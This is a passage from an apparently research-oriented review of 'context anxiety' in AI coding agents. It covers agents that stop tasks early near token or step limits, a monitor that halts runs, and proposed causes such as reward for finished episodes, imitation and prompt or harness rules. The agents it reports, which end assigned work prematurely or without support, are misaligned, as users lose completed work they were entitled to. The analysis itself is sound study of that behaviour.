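| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
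| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 5% target did not hold for GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, where the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because longer runs are checked more often, which gives them more chances to cross the threshold. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, because total costs fell by about 45% while the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. A developer who chose a threshold by cost per solved task alone could get a system that quits expensive tasks, even though the agent itself has no incentive to quit.

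### Possible causes of early stopping

Cognition's test with the larger window supports the claim that agents respond to signs of their remaining budget. None of these studies tested whether the agents learned to do so from the endings of training episodes.

Training is a plausible cause of this early finishing. If unfinished work earns no reward, an agent gets more reward by wrapping up before the limit, and it can use a step counter like SWE-Master's to time this. Sonnet 4.5 ran many commands in parallel at first and became more cautious near the limit, so Cognition suspects that Anthropic trained it to be aware of how many tokens its commands would produce. Anthropic describes the model as having built-in awareness of its available tokens. This awareness could let the model respond to a limit, but it doesn't explain why the model responded by finishing early.

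Opus 4.5 behaved differently in the same software, so the cause must be at least partly in the model. But Anthropic may have changed the rewards, the limits or the training data, or the newer model may have been better at judging its remaining space. A direct test would train two copies of a model, changing only the scoring of truncated episodes, and then give both false token counts.

Context anxiety may also come from imitation. Language models learn from human text, in which people often decline to write out something very long, and sometimes from other models' responses. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions without context anxiety to puzzles with even numbers of disks. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of context anxiety fell from 63% to 34%. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, whereas training on all correct solutions, including those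 with context anxiety, reduced it to 46.7%. This training used no rewards, so imitation alone can weaken the habit, but the result doesn't show where the habit came from.

The prompt can also affect when an agent stops. According to Anthropic's prompting guide, Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work" near its context limit if the prompt doesn't mention that the software will compact the context. Wrapping up early is then a reasonable response to incomplete information. But the missing information doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.5 stopped with plenty of context left, or why Cognition had to repeat its instructions.

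Liu's experiment gives the clearest evidence that the software around a model affects when it stops. With the same model and prompt, changing the rule for accepting an answer reduced unsupported stops from 47 to 0. Fei and colleagues attribute their agents' failures to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. But six of the eight used the same software, Claude Code, and the other two each combined a different model with different software. No model ran in more than one kind of software, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the software's.
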